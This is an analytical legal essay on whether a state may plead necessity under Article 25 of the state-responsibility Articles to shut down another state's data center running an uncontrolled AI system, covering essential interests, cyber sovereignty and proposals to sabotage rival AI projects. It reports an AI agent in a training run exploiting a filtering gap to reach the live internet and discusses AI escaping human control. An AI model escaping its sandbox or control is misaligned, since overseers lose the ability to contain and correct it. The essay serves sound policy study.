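# Weighing essential interests when one state disables another state's data centers to stop a dangerous AI system

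## The necessity rule and the case it is applied to

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation to another state, and what follows if it has. The standard text is the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001 along with a commentary. Although the Articles are not a treaty, they matter because they largely record customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt 2021) treats the Articles as a generally reliable restatement of that law.

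A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The Articles list six circumstances that preclude wrongfulness: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. While such a circumstance lasts, the breach is not wrongful, but the obligation remains, and the state must comply again once the circumstance ends. The Articles leave open whether the state should pay for the losses it caused. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1997, Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning work on a joint dam project on the Danube. It conceded that it would owe its treaty partner compensation even if the plea succeeded.

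Necessity, covered by Article 25, differs from the other five. Consent, self-defence and countermeasures all depend on something the other state did first. Force majeure covers conduct the state could not avoid, and distress covers an official saving lives in his or her charge. A state that pleads necessity chose to break its obligation because it saw no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, often harming a state that had done nothing wrong. A government that disables data centers abroad to stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe, here meaning mass death or the lasting collapse of a society's basic functions, would be in roughly that position, though no court has decided such a case.

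### State A, State H and the data center

Suppose a data center in State H, the host state, runs an AI system that its operator can no longer control. The same machines run some of State H's public services, such as hospital records, benefit payments and tax collection. State H's government did not build the system and cannot stop it. State A, the acting state, has evidence that the system is about to cause a catastrophe, so it breaks into the data center remotely and shuts it down, which also takes down the public services. State A will have to plead necessity.

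Governments have begun to plan for AI incidents that could lead to a case like this. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run, meant to see only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filtering and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It has since resumed, using offline environments that its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes. Within days of the failure, the United States and China agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

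OpenAI could stop its own run, but in this example the operator can't, and the machines are in another country.

### How Article 25 is built

The article is a prohibition with a gap in it. A state may not plead necessity unless its act

- is the only way for it to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril (paragraph 1(a)), and
- does not seriously impair an essential interest of any state to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole (paragraph 1(b)).

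Even a state that passes both tests loses the plea if

- the obligation it broke excludes necessity (paragraph 2(a)), or
- it contributed to the situation itself (paragraph 2(b)).

The Commission chose the negative wording to mark the plea as exceptional and to discourage abuse. As an example of abuse, its commentary cites Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German government defended as necessity.

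The wording can change how permissive the rule looks. Rule 26 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, phrases necessity as a permission: a state may act when certain conditions hold. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, points out that the text of Rule 26 also omits Article 25's conditions on serious impairment and contribution. Both appear in the experts' explanation of the rule, so Schaller finds no substantive difference. Someone who read only the rule would still think the plea is more widely available than it is. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that the conditions are customary law, that a state must meet all of them, and that the state making the plea is not the sole judge of whether it has.

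The shutdown in State H mainly tests two parts of the necessity rule. The first is the interest State A claims to be protecting, and the peril to it. An interest is essential, roughly, if it matters so much to a state, its people or the international community that the law will tolerate a breach to save it. The second is the shutdown's effect on the essential interests of State H and everyone else. Lawyers disagree about whether serious harm to those interests rules out a plea of necessity or is only weighed against the interest State A is protecting.

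On the remaining conditions, take State A's case at its best and assume that it meets them. These are large assumptions.

The act must be the only way to protect the essential interest. State A cannot plead necessity if a lawful alternative exists, even one that costs more or is less convenient. Cooperation with other states or through an international organization counts as an alternative. State A must ask State H to shut the system down if State H could do so. Arimatsu and Schmitt add that where several methods have about the same chance of working, the acting state may use only the one that does least harm to others. Actual pleas tend to have difficulty meeting this requirement. The Court was not convinced that Hungary had no other option, and an arbitral tribunal made a similar observation about measures that Burundi had taken against a Libyan investment company.

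A state cannot invoke necessity if its contribution to the emergency was substantial and not merely incidental. The Court also found that Hungary had helped to bring about the situation it relied on. State A would have difficulty invoking necessity if its own agencies had trained the runaway system or knowingly let it spread.

A state cannot plead necessity for breaching an obligation that rules out the plea, either expressly or by its purpose. Certain humanitarian conventions rule it out because their drafters wrote them for emergencies. We assume that State A owes State H no such obligation apart from the ban on force, which needs separate treatment.

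### What State A breaks

State A needs an excuse only if it has breached an obligation. Leaving aside any special treaty between the two countries, the main rules it may have breached are sovereignty and non-intervention. Under the rule of sovereignty, a state may not interfere on another's territory without consent. Non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other is free to decide for itself.

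States disagree about how sovereignty applies in cyberspace. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts them into three camps. For France and the African Union, any unauthorized access to computer infrastructure on foreign territory is a violation, whatever its effects. For most Western states and the Tallinn experts, a violation depends on physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United Kingdom has declined since 2018 to accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

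State A is in breach under the French and African standard as soon as it enters the network. It is very probably in breach under the effects standard once the machines stop, since a shutdown is a loss of functionality and State H's government has lost services that it runs. But Arimatsu and Schmitt note that states have not settled where the threshold lies short of damage, injury or *permanent* loss of functionality. They give the example of an operation that repeatedly cuts a country's electricity for short periods and breaks nothing. France would probably call that a violation, and others might not. A short shutdown that State H can reverse is similarly ambiguous, though the public services on the machines strengthen State H's complaint.

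The United Kingdom does not treat sovereignty as a rule in itself, so on its view the question is whether the shutdown breaches the rule of non-intervention, which it reads broadly. If State H's government had decided to let the AI system keep running, the shutdown overrides State H's policy choice and begins to look like coercion. In the standing example, State H would also have liked the system off, and it is hard to see what State A is coercing it to do. A state that holds the British position might therefore conclude that it had broken no obligation and did not need Article 25. The position leads to Kurosaki's paradox, in which the same government that describes AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets" has left itself little legal ground to complain when a foreign state breaks into it. Most other states that have addressed the question treat sovereignty as a rule, so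 on their view State A would still need the plea of necessity.

### Why the better-known defences do not reach State H

Governments that respond to hostile cyber operations usually reach for self-defence or countermeasures. Neither fits well when the host state has done nothing wrong.

Self-defence requires an armed attack, and State H has not attacked anyone. Some states, including the United States, hold that a victim may act in self-defence against a non-state group on foreign soil if the territorial state is unwilling or unable to deal with it. That view is controversial, and the International Court of Justice showed discomfort with self-defence against non-state attackers in 2004 and 2005. Applying the doctrine to software that nobody controls would extend it further. It is also unsettled whether an operation that wrecks a financial system without physically damaging anything can be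 an armed attack, and an AI system might well do its damage that way.

Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. They require a wrong attributable to that other state, and a state may not take them in anticipation. Failing to act could be such a wrong. Many states accept a duty of due diligence, under which a state must take feasible measures to end cyber operations from its territory that seriously harm others. If State H knew about the system and did nothing, it could be in breach of that duty, which could justify countermeasures. Israel, for one, denies that this duty applies to cyber activities. In the standing example, State H has not breached the duty anyway, because there is nothing it can do. Arimatsu and Schmitt consider almost the same situation, with hackers in place of an AI system and a host state powerless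 to stop them, and conclude that necessity could cover the response where countermeasures could not.

A countermeasure is lawful only against the state that did wrong, but Schaller notes that networks cross borders, so shutting down infrastructure in one country can cut off services in several others. Even if State H were at fault, State A would need a different legal justification for harm to a neighbouring country whose clinics depend on State H's data center.

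Necessity can supply the answer because it does not depend on who caused the danger. A state can invoke it in response to a flood as well as a hacker's attack. France has stated that it may invoke the plea against cyberattacks too small to count as armed attacks, although Schaller, writing in 2017, knew of no case in which a state had invoked it over a cyber incident. Lawyers worry that the plea is so broad. James Crawford, who guided the Articles through their final years at the Commission, placed necessity at the "outer edge of the tolerance of international law for otherwise wrongful conduct". The limits on the plea matter a great deal if a state may use it to break its obligations to an innocent country, and paragraph 1(b) is the limit that protects that country directly.

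### The limit on force

State A could also bomb the building. Article 25 offers it very little help if it does, for two separate reasons.

Under Article 26, none of the six circumstances excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states accept no departure from it. The commentary counts the prohibition of aggression among these norms. The Commission gave the other reason necessity cannot excuse the use of force in paragraph 21 of its commentary to Article 25. The plea is not meant for conduct already regulated by primary obligations (the rules on what states must and must not do, as opposed to the rules on what follows a breach), and the Commission singled out the use of force. The United Nations Charter bans force, with exceptions chiefly for self-defence and authorization by the Security Council. Emergencies are to be considered under those rules, so a state that fits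 neither exception cannot plead necessity instead.

The Commission's historical examples include two violent acts, but neither is much of a precedent for an air strike on a working building in another country today. In 1837 British forces entered United States territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship that was supplying Canadian insurgents, but the commentary notes that the law on force then had quite a different basis. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a stranded tanker that was leaking oil towards the Cornish coast, but the wreck lay outside territorial waters and no state protested.

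Arimatsu and Schmitt report that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts disagreed about whether necessity can justify force. Some held that only self-defence or Security Council authorization can, and that force by its nature harms an essential interest of the state it hits, so it would fail paragraph 1(b) in any event. The others thought necessity could justify force in limited circumstances, because a state might otherwise have no lawful response to a grave danger that falls short of an armed attack or that it cannot attribute to anyone. Schaller agrees with the first group, arguing that the Charter's whole ban on force is peremptory. Arimatsu and Schmitt reject that argument. They say that a peremptory norm admits no exceptions and the ban on force plainly has some, so only the narrower ban on aggression qualifies. They may be right, but necessity still would not justify State A's air strike.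 Paragraph 21 rules it out whether or not the ban on force is peremptory, and an unprovoked strike on a blameless country is hard to distinguish from aggression.

The second group also observed that an act can count as force without destroying or injuring anything, for instance if it permanently stops a system from functioning. So a cyber operation that permanently disables State H's servers may count as force, as bombing them would, while one that shuts them down but leaves them able to restart probably does not. A reversible remote shutdown is therefore the main case to consider under Article 25. Bombing mostly falls outside the article, and even the Tallinn experts who would have allowed some force under it had limited circumstances in mind.

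## What makes an interest essential

State A's side of the test and State H's both depend on the phrase "essential interest", which the Articles do not define. Lawyers interpret it using past disputes, mostly about unpaid debts and the environment, two commentaries that the International Law Commission wrote twenty-one years apart, and a few government statements about cyber operations.

### From survival to public services

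Schaller traces the doctrine of necessity to Alberico Gentili and Hugo Grotius in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when writers thought of it as a state's right to save itself. The early disputes fit that idea. In 1832 Portugal took treaty-protected property from British subjects to supply troops who were putting down internal disturbances. The British government's lawyers advised that the treaty still left Portugal free to do what was indispensable to its safety "and even to the very existence of the State", according to the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary, published in 2007.

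In the Russian Indemnity case of 1912, an arbitral tribunal considered when financial hardship can excuse a state from a treaty obligation. Russia claimed interest from the Ottoman Empire for its delay in compensating Russian subjects for their losses in the war of 1877–78. The Ottoman government pleaded that its finances had been in extreme difficulty. Russia accepted that a treaty obligation can weaken when performing it would be "self-destructive", and the tribunal adopted that word as the standard. The tribunal still rejected the plea. The sum was about 6 million francs, and Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, points out that in the same period the empire was borrowing at favourable rates and paying off a large part of its public debt, estimated at 350 million francs. Manton treats the case as one about the size of the danger: the empire may well have had an essential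 interest in its economic stability, but such a small payment could not put that stability in grave peril.

By 1930 some governments were describing a broader class of interests. The League of Nations was preparing a conference on codifying international law and had asked states whether a government is responsible if it repudiates its foreign debts. The International Law Commission (1980) reproduced South Africa's answer in its session report. South Africa thought it unreasonable to expect a state, even one whose existence was not at risk, to close its schools and courts, disband its police and neglect public services to the point of anarchy merely to pay its lenders.

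The same idea came up in the Société commerciale de Belgique case before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. Two arbitral awards had ordered Greece to pay a Belgian company. Greece was slow to pay, and Belgium asked the Court to declare Greece in breach. In May 1939 counsel for Greece argued that a government's duty to keep its essential public services running outweighs its duty to pay its debts. Counsel for Belgium agreed with the principle and did not really dispute Greece's account of its finances. He wanted an assurance that Greece was unable to pay, not just unwilling, and that it was suspending the debt rather than cancelling it.

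The words "essential public services" came from the two governments. The judges held that they had no mandate to decide whether Greece was justified, and added that they could not have done so without first verifying its finances and the effect payment would have. The Commission later inferred that the judges had implicitly accepted the principle. That is a fairly weak basis for a rule, since the two governments agreed on the principle and the Court did not have to test it. But Greece was able to base its case largely on administration and public services, which the "self-destructive" standard of 1912 would hardly have allowed.

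### The 1980 list

In 1980 the Commission adopted draft Article 33, the forerunner of Article 25. Roberto Ago, its rapporteur on state responsibility, had given examples of what a state might plead necessity to protect, and Manton quotes them. They include "the continued functioning of its essential services". The International Law Commission put a very similar list into its own commentary that year. Besides the existence of the state, it named

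- political or economic survival
- the conditions in which essential services can function
- internal peace
- the survival of part of the population
- the ecological preservation of some or all of the territory.

State A and State H each have an interest on this list. State A wants to protect part of its population from mass death, which falls under survival, and State H wants its hospital records and benefit payments back, which fall under services.

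The Commission widened the class because it found that states had pleaded interests other than their own existence more often than survival, and that those pleas had caused less controversy. In the 1920s, for example, Greece settled refugees from Turkey on land belonging to Bulgarians who had left the country but had a treaty right to return. A League of Nations enquiry reported that Greece could no longer evict the refugees and proposed that it compensate the owners. The Commission classed the refugees' need for immediate shelter as an essential interest. It also cited Russia's 1893 decree banning seal hunting in an area of the high seas near its coast, where hunters threatened to wipe out the herd. Schaller reports doubts about whether Russia was pleading necessity at all, which weakens that precedent.

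One of the Commission's hypothetical examples comes close to State A's situation. A fire is spreading through a forest that lies on both sides of a border, and the neighbouring state has neither the time nor the means to put it out. The Commission thought that a state could plead necessity for urgent action on its neighbour's territory if nothing else would save the forest. An uncontrolled AI system in a data center is a similar problem if the host government cannot stop it. The cases differ in the harm done, though, because putting out a fire on a neighbour's land probably helps the neighbour, whereas State A takes down State H's public services along with the AI system.

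The Commission declined to sort essential interests into fixed categories because it thought that how essential an interest is depends on the state's situation at the time, which made the exercise pointless. One member doubted that anyone could determine objectively whether a state had an essential interest at stake, and he would have preferred to leave necessity out of the draft. The others believed that strict conditions would limit abuse.

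One of those conditions protects State H, because the Commission insisted that the interest a state sacrifices must be less important than the interest it saves. The Commission said this mattered particularly because it had refused to limit the plea to survival. If only a state fighting for its existence could plead necessity, the question of whether the other side had more to lose would rarely arise, but it comes up often once a state can plead the health of a forest or the running of its post offices.

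In its 2001 commentary, the International Law Commission kept the open-ended approach but shortened the list of examples. The list includes the environment, the existence of the state and its people in a public emergency, and the safety of civilians, but no longer essential services. The change probably makes no difference, since the Commission repeated that whether an interest is essential "depends on all the circumstances, and cannot be prejudged". It also made clear that the interest may belong to the state, its people or the international community as a whole.

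The survival test has not entirely disappeared. Manton finds that some of the tribunals that heard claims arising from Argentina's financial crisis accepted water and sewage services as essential, while others went back to asking whether the state's existence was in danger. He thinks the second group was wrong, partly because nobody really knows what would end a state's existence. Most countries that have gone through a financial collapse or lost a war still exist.

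### The dams on the Danube

The International Court of Justice gave its fullest treatment of necessity in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build the dams. Hungary stopped work in 1989, alleging that the project posed grave risks to its environment. Slovakia later took over Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute.

The Court had "no difficulty" in accepting that Hungary's concerns for the natural environment in the affected region related to an essential interest. Hungary did not have to show that the state, or even a large part of its population, was in danger.

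Hungary still lost, partly because it had helped to bring the situation about. Manton reports that the Court also found the dangers long-term and uncertain, and the law requires more than a fear that something might happen. The two countries had already put a great deal of work and money into the project. Hungary also had alternatives: it might have dealt with the environmental problems by other means, and negotiations were under way that could have led to a review of the project and more time to finish it.

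The judgment is good authority that an essential interest can be much less serious than a state's survival. It is less useful for deciding how much less serious, because the plea was going to fail on other grounds and a generous view of the interest would not have changed the outcome. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on the judgment two years later in M/V Saiga (No. 2), but Schaller cites that case only on whether the conditions for necessity are customary law.

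Von Pezold v Zimbabwe, an investment arbitration decided in 2015, is a better example of an interest that did not qualify. Settlers and war veterans had invaded privately owned farms, and Zimbabwe pleaded necessity. The tribunal found no threat to an essential interest of the state as a whole. The interest at stake was the political survival of the president and the government, who depended on the invaders' support. Other facts supported this finding. Voters had rejected the land reforms in a referendum, and the police could have controlled the invasions. Zimbabwe had also not declared a state of emergency under its own law, which the tribunal counted as evidence but did not treat as decisive.

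Manton concludes from this that courts can review a state's claim about its own interests, even if they usually defer to it. If State A shut down the data center because the AI system was publishing documents that would make its president lose an election, it would be protecting the president's interest rather than the state's. State H would have the same problem if the only government system on the machines was one the ruling party used to track its opponents.

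### What governments say about cyber operations

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes an essential interest as one "of fundamental and great importance to the State concerned". The words "fundamental" and "great importance" do little to clarify "essential", but "to the State concerned" is useful because it allows the same service to be essential in one country and not in another.

*Plea of necessity*, from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), quotes statements by eight states. Only Germany and the Netherlands indicate which interests they would regard as essential. The others restate the conditions in Article 25 more or less closely, although the Czech Republic adds, in a February 2024 paper, that the damage need not be physical.

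Germany's 2021 statement offers two ways to show that an interest is essential. A state can point to the importance of the threatened infrastructure to the country as a whole, and some critical infrastructure may qualify. It can also point to the harm. Germany considers protecting citizens against serious physical harm an essential interest of every state, whether or not anyone has targeted critical infrastructure. State A would rely on the harm. It would not have to predict whether the AI system would attack the power grid or the water supply or do something nobody had thought of, as long as it could show that people were going to die. State H could argue from the infrastructure, and also from the harm if patients were at risk. Germany also warns against assuming too quickly that an interest is essential.

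The Dutch government was more concrete in 2019, saying that electricity, water supply and banking "certainly" count as essential interests. It also suggested that a state might be able to invoke necessity if nearly the whole internet became inaccessible or the financial markets suffered severe shocks, but not for mere inconvenience. If State H's banks ran on the data center, the Dutch list would cover them. Benefit payments and tax collection are not on the list, but the government presented it as a set of examples.

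These statements are better evidence of what the two governments would argue in their own defence than of what the law is. Both governments were thinking of themselves as victims of a cyber operation, which gave them strong reason to describe their essential interests broadly. Neither considered what its description would mean if it were the one shutting down another state's computers.

### Who decides

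Many governments already keep a list of critical infrastructure, and the simplest approach would be to treat everything on it as essential. Schaller cites Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann, who think it reasonable to assume that other states would accept the protection of critical infrastructure as an essential interest. There is also a principled argument for letting each state decide which of its interests are essential. Manton finds it hard to see how a tribunal could tell a state what is exceptionally important to it. He draws a comparison with the European Court of Human Rights, which sometimes has to decide whether a public emergency threatens the life of a nation. As of 2016, the court had never rejected a government's claim that one did, and had concentrated instead on whether the government's measures were strictly required.

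A tribunal could take State A's word that its interest was essential, because State A would still have to prove a grave and imminent peril and show that it had no other way to deal with it. This would work much less well for State H, because the only question left would be whether the shutdown had seriously impaired the interest. A government that wanted to protect its data centers from foreign interference could put all of them on its list, including those that only train AI models.

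The Tallinn experts rejected self-designation, and Schaller agrees, worrying that the acting state could escape an inconvenient obligation just by calling its interests essential. Arimatsu and Schmitt likewise hold that listing something as critical infrastructure shows how much a state values it but does not settle whether it is legally essential. Self-designation is also hard to reconcile with the Danube judgment, under which a state is not the sole judge of its own plea.

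Arimatsu and Schmitt would instead ask what is reasonable in the circumstances, and they use a port as an example. Keeping the main ports open is probably an essential interest for a country that gets most of its food, medicine or fuel by sea, but it may not be for one that brings in the same goods by road. Even in the second country, a particular cargo, such as vaccines during a pandemic, could be essential although the port was not.

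The example carries over well to data centers because it separates the facility from what passes through it. State H has an essential interest in its hospitals being able to treat people, but no obvious one in a particular building full of servers. If the hospitals can switch to a copy of their records in another city, the shutdown may not affect an essential interest, just as a country with good roads can do without its port. If the only copy is in the data center, State H is like the country that depends on the sea. The company that runs the AI system will lose money in either case. Arimatsu and Schmitt count a state's overall economic well-being as an essential interest, but one company's losses would seldom affect it.

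Reasonableness is hard for State A to judge because it must do so before acting, and about another country, while a tribunal judges afterwards, knowing the facts. State A may have watched the AI system for weeks and still not know that the benefits agency rents space on the same machines. A published list of critical infrastructure would help, even if it proves nothing by itself, because State A could hardly claim not to have known that a data center mattered if State H had said so publicly.

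According to Schaller, the legal scholar Sarah Heathcote would also require some consensus in the international community that an interest is essential. That would prevent a state from inventing essential interests when it needed them. It is less clear how much consensus there is. In 2014 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States proposed a common definition of critical infrastructure, and all five agreed on communications, energy, health care, transport and water. Even among these close allies, only some added government facilities, information technology and banking, which the Dutch government considers an obvious case. Schaller expects China and Russia to draw the boundaries differently.

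Consensus also takes time to form. In 1980 the International Law Commission observed that states had come to see the ecological balance as an essential interest mainly over the previous twenty years. A state that had acted earlier to save an ecosystem might have failed Heathcote's test, however serious the damage. This is less of a problem for State A, because only the interest needs consensus, and no government disputes that preventing mass death is essential. Governments disagree about whether AI systems are likely to cause mass death, but that disagreement bears on whether there is a grave and imminent peril.

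Of these approaches, reasonableness in the circumstances fits the Commission's text best, because under the commentary whether an interest is essential depends on the circumstances. A state's own list and the degree of international agreement are then evidence of what is reasonable. State H would have a very strong case for a hospital system that it has listed for years, in a sector that other countries also treat as critical, and a weak case for a data center that it added to its list the week before the shutdown.

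### The same standard for both states

Whichever standard a tribunal picks, it should apply it to State H as well as to State A. Both halves of the test use the same words, as they did in the 1980 draft, and the Commission didn't distinguish between the two uses in either commentary. One could still argue for reading the words narrowly for the acting state and broadly for the host state, because necessity is supposed to be exceptional and State H has done nothing wrong. But "grave" and "seriously" already let a tribunal be strict with one state or lenient with the other. A government would also find it awkward to read the words broadly for itself and narrowly for others. If the Netherlands can breach an obligation to save its banking system, it can't easily maintain that another country's banks are not essential.

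The table shows how the candidate standards apply to State A and State H, assuming the danger is real and would reach State A. It does not account for how badly the shutdown damages each service.

| Standard | State A: preventing mass death | State H: hospital records | State H: tax collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of the state | Yes, if the catastrophe is large enough | No | Only if the state would collapse without it |
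| The state's own designation | Yes | Yes, if listed | Yes, if listed |
| Reasonableness in the circumstances | Yes | Yes, if hospitals cannot treat patients without them | Depends on how long the state can pay its bills |
| International consensus | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

State A has a strong case on every row. Preventing mass death is about as essential as an interest can be, and it could meet even the standard of 1912 if the catastrophe was bad enough. State H's case varies greatly with the standard. Under the survival test, it has almost nothing to weigh against State A's interest, because a country does not cease to exist when its hospital records go offline. Under any of the broader standards, at least some of its services count.

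The widening of the class of essential interests since 1912, which helped Greece with its debts and Hungary with its environmental argument, therefore mostly works against State A. It would help a state acting against a smaller danger, such as an AI system that was emptying bank accounts but not killing anyone. That state would need a broad standard for its own interest to count as essential, but the same standard would also protect whatever State H was running on the machines.

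The burden of proof adds to State A's difficulty. Manton notes that the state pleading necessity must persuade the tribunal that it has met every condition. That includes the condition about other states' interests, so State A must show that the shutdown did not seriously impair any essential interest of State H. To do that, it has to find out what else was running in the data center.

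## Averting AI catastrophe as an interest of the acting state

State A also has to prove its own half of the case, which is that the shutdown protected something essential from a danger that was real and close. Its argument has three premises:

1. Protecting its population from mass death, or from the lasting collapse of society's basic functions, is an essential interest of State A.
2. The AI system in State H's data center threatens that interest.
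3. The evidence establishes the threat, and the threat is imminent.

If these are true, and nothing but the shutdown would have stopped the system, State A satisfies paragraph 1(a) of Article 25.

Hardly anyone would contest the first premise, since preventing mass death is an essential interest by almost any standard a tribunal might apply. State H would gain nothing by disputing it, because it will want to claim that protecting its own patients is essential too. It would do better to argue that the system was not going to kill anyone, or that State A had no good reason to think it would.

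Those arguments concern the peril, not the interest. The interest is what State A has to lose, and the peril is the threat to that interest. The two are easy to confuse here because "preventing an AI catastrophe" sounds like an interest but includes a prediction that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. Suppose a government shuts down a chemical plant across the border. Nobody disputes its interest in protecting its citizens from poisoning, but it still needs chemists to show that the plant was about to leak. On Manton's reading, the Ottoman plea of 1912 failed on much the same distinction.

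The peril must also be grave. Arimatsu and Schmitt take gravity to cover both how severe the harm would be and how certain it is. On severity, the Tallinn experts asked for a threat that would destroy the interest or leave it "largely dysfunctional". Mass death clearly meets that standard, but State A would find certainty much harder to show.

### Kinds of AI catastrophe

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of rival states that use AI to gain military power, terrorists who use it to build weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. For Article 25, it is more useful to sort these dangers by what State A would lose.

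Mass death is the clearest case. An AI system might help someone design and release a pathogen, or do so by itself after its operator had lost control. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AI's main threat to national security is that individuals and small groups could get weapons that only states can build now. This threat fits the first premise. But if the danger comes from a person using the system, State A may have a lawful alternative, such as asking State H to arrest the person or asking the operator to close the account.

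The collapse of infrastructure is nearly as clear a case. In the statements that the CCDCOE collects, Germany accepts that large-scale loss of function can be a grave peril even if nobody is physically hurt, and the Netherlands and the Czech Republic do not require physical damage. Germany and the Czech Republic add that a state may act before it knows the full extent of the damage. This matters for AI because State A might know that a system had got into the controls of its power grid without knowing how long the outage would last.

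A state could also lose its political independence. The Commission's 1980 list included a state's existence and its political survival, so a country facing conquest, or an ultimatum it could not refuse, has an essential interest at stake. The threat is harder to assess when independence erodes slowly. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, has listed the powers that enthusiasts expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks better than people. One of them is the ability to manipulate and reprogram a rival's political system. Fearon considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. That could leave a country much worse off, but it would be difficult to say when its independence was in grave peril.

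The remaining candidate is the loss of a military or economic lead. Some of the best-known arguments for sabotaging foreign AI projects depend on it, though it isn't a catastrophe in the sense of mass death or social collapse.

### Falling behind a rival

In a variation of the example, State H is a rival of State A, and State H's government controls the AI project, which is going well. State A is afraid of what State H will be able to do when the project is finished.

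Hendrycks and colleagues expect states in this position to sabotage each other. They think that a state with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overwhelm any other. They propose using the threat of sabotage as a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would know that if it made a bid for dominance, others would disable its project, so none would make one. The methods of sabotage range from covertly degrading a training run to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers.

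Their case for treating a rival's project as a threat to survival is that the rival could either lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and hold a power that nobody else could resist. Strategists reach the same conclusion either way, so they may not need to know which possibility they face, but State A's lawyers do. The first is essentially the standing example, with a rival in place of a helpless host. In the second, the system does what its owners want, and State A will come to harm only if a foreign government decides to harm it.

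Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the second branch. They argue that a state with exclusive access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Critics at the research organization RAND had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the bid for dominance, that such a bid can be considered an act of war, and that sabotage in response is self-defence.

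This is premature as law. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. In *Attacking Big Data* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. They also conclude that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention, which leaves little basis for countermeasures. They think carefully designed sabotage might break no rule, but they test it against the ban on force and the rule of non-intervention. Most states that have taken a position would also apply a rule of sovereignty. Under that rule, State A may well need a legal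 excuse for its sabotage, and necessity is the only one left.

Whether a state can claim that a rival's AI threatens its survival depends largely on whether a lead in AI would let one state dominate another. Fearon doubts that it would, at least when the weaker state has nuclear weapons. A country that can destroy some of its attacker's cities is dangerous to invade however good the attacker's drones are. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the country could deliver a bomb in other ways, such as smuggling one in. Disarming it with a first strike would require an enormous number of things to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If Fearon is right, the United States and China, the countries people usually have in mind when they discuss MAIM, would have the weakest claim that a rival's AI threatens their survival. A country without nuclear weapons would have a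 better claim, but it would probably be less able to carry out the sabotage.

In his RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects on different grounds. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country a complete advantage over another. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and his colleague Oscar Delaney also question whether one state could get decisively ahead. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two critics note that the American and Chinese programs are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could be decisive once AI systems do AI research without human help, because each generation would build the next at machine speed. They call this an "intelligence recursion". Their answer is reasonable, since leading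 companies plan to automate their research, but it is a forecast, and State A would be asking a court to accept it as established fact.

Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, being ahead is not itself an essential interest. The Commission's examples are things a state needs to exist or to look after its people, and most countries have never led the world in anything military. If State A did have an essential interest in not falling behind, State H would have the same interest, and successful sabotage would seriously impair it. State A's argument would therefore defeat its own plea under paragraph 1(b).

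State A should therefore argue that it would lose its independence, and treat State H's lead as the cause. That makes the interest essential, but State A must then prove that State H's project would succeed, that State H would keep control of the result and choose to use it against State A, and that State A would be unable to resist. If each of these four steps had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent.

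A state that followed the MAIM proposal would also face problems under other parts of Article 25. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest early, milder acts of sabotage, partly to communicate "rising discomfort" to a rival. The plea covers only what is strictly necessary to avert the peril, which excludes an operation meant to send a message. States racing each other also help create the danger they complain of, which is a problem under the rule on contribution. A state can also respond to a rival's lead by lawful means. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to deter AI-related conflict by making the country's own AI industry more resilient. Mazarr would add formal promises not to attack and better intelligence about the other side. If measures like these would keep State A safe, sabotage is not the only way to do so.

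*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises another problem for MAIM, which is that large projects may become very hard to sabotage covertly or by cyberattack. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. A state that had planned to rely on necessity would also have no effective method that Article 25 covers.

### How certain State A must be

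In the standing example, nobody controls the AI system, and State H would be glad to see it stopped. State A's interest is clearly essential, but it still has to prove the peril.

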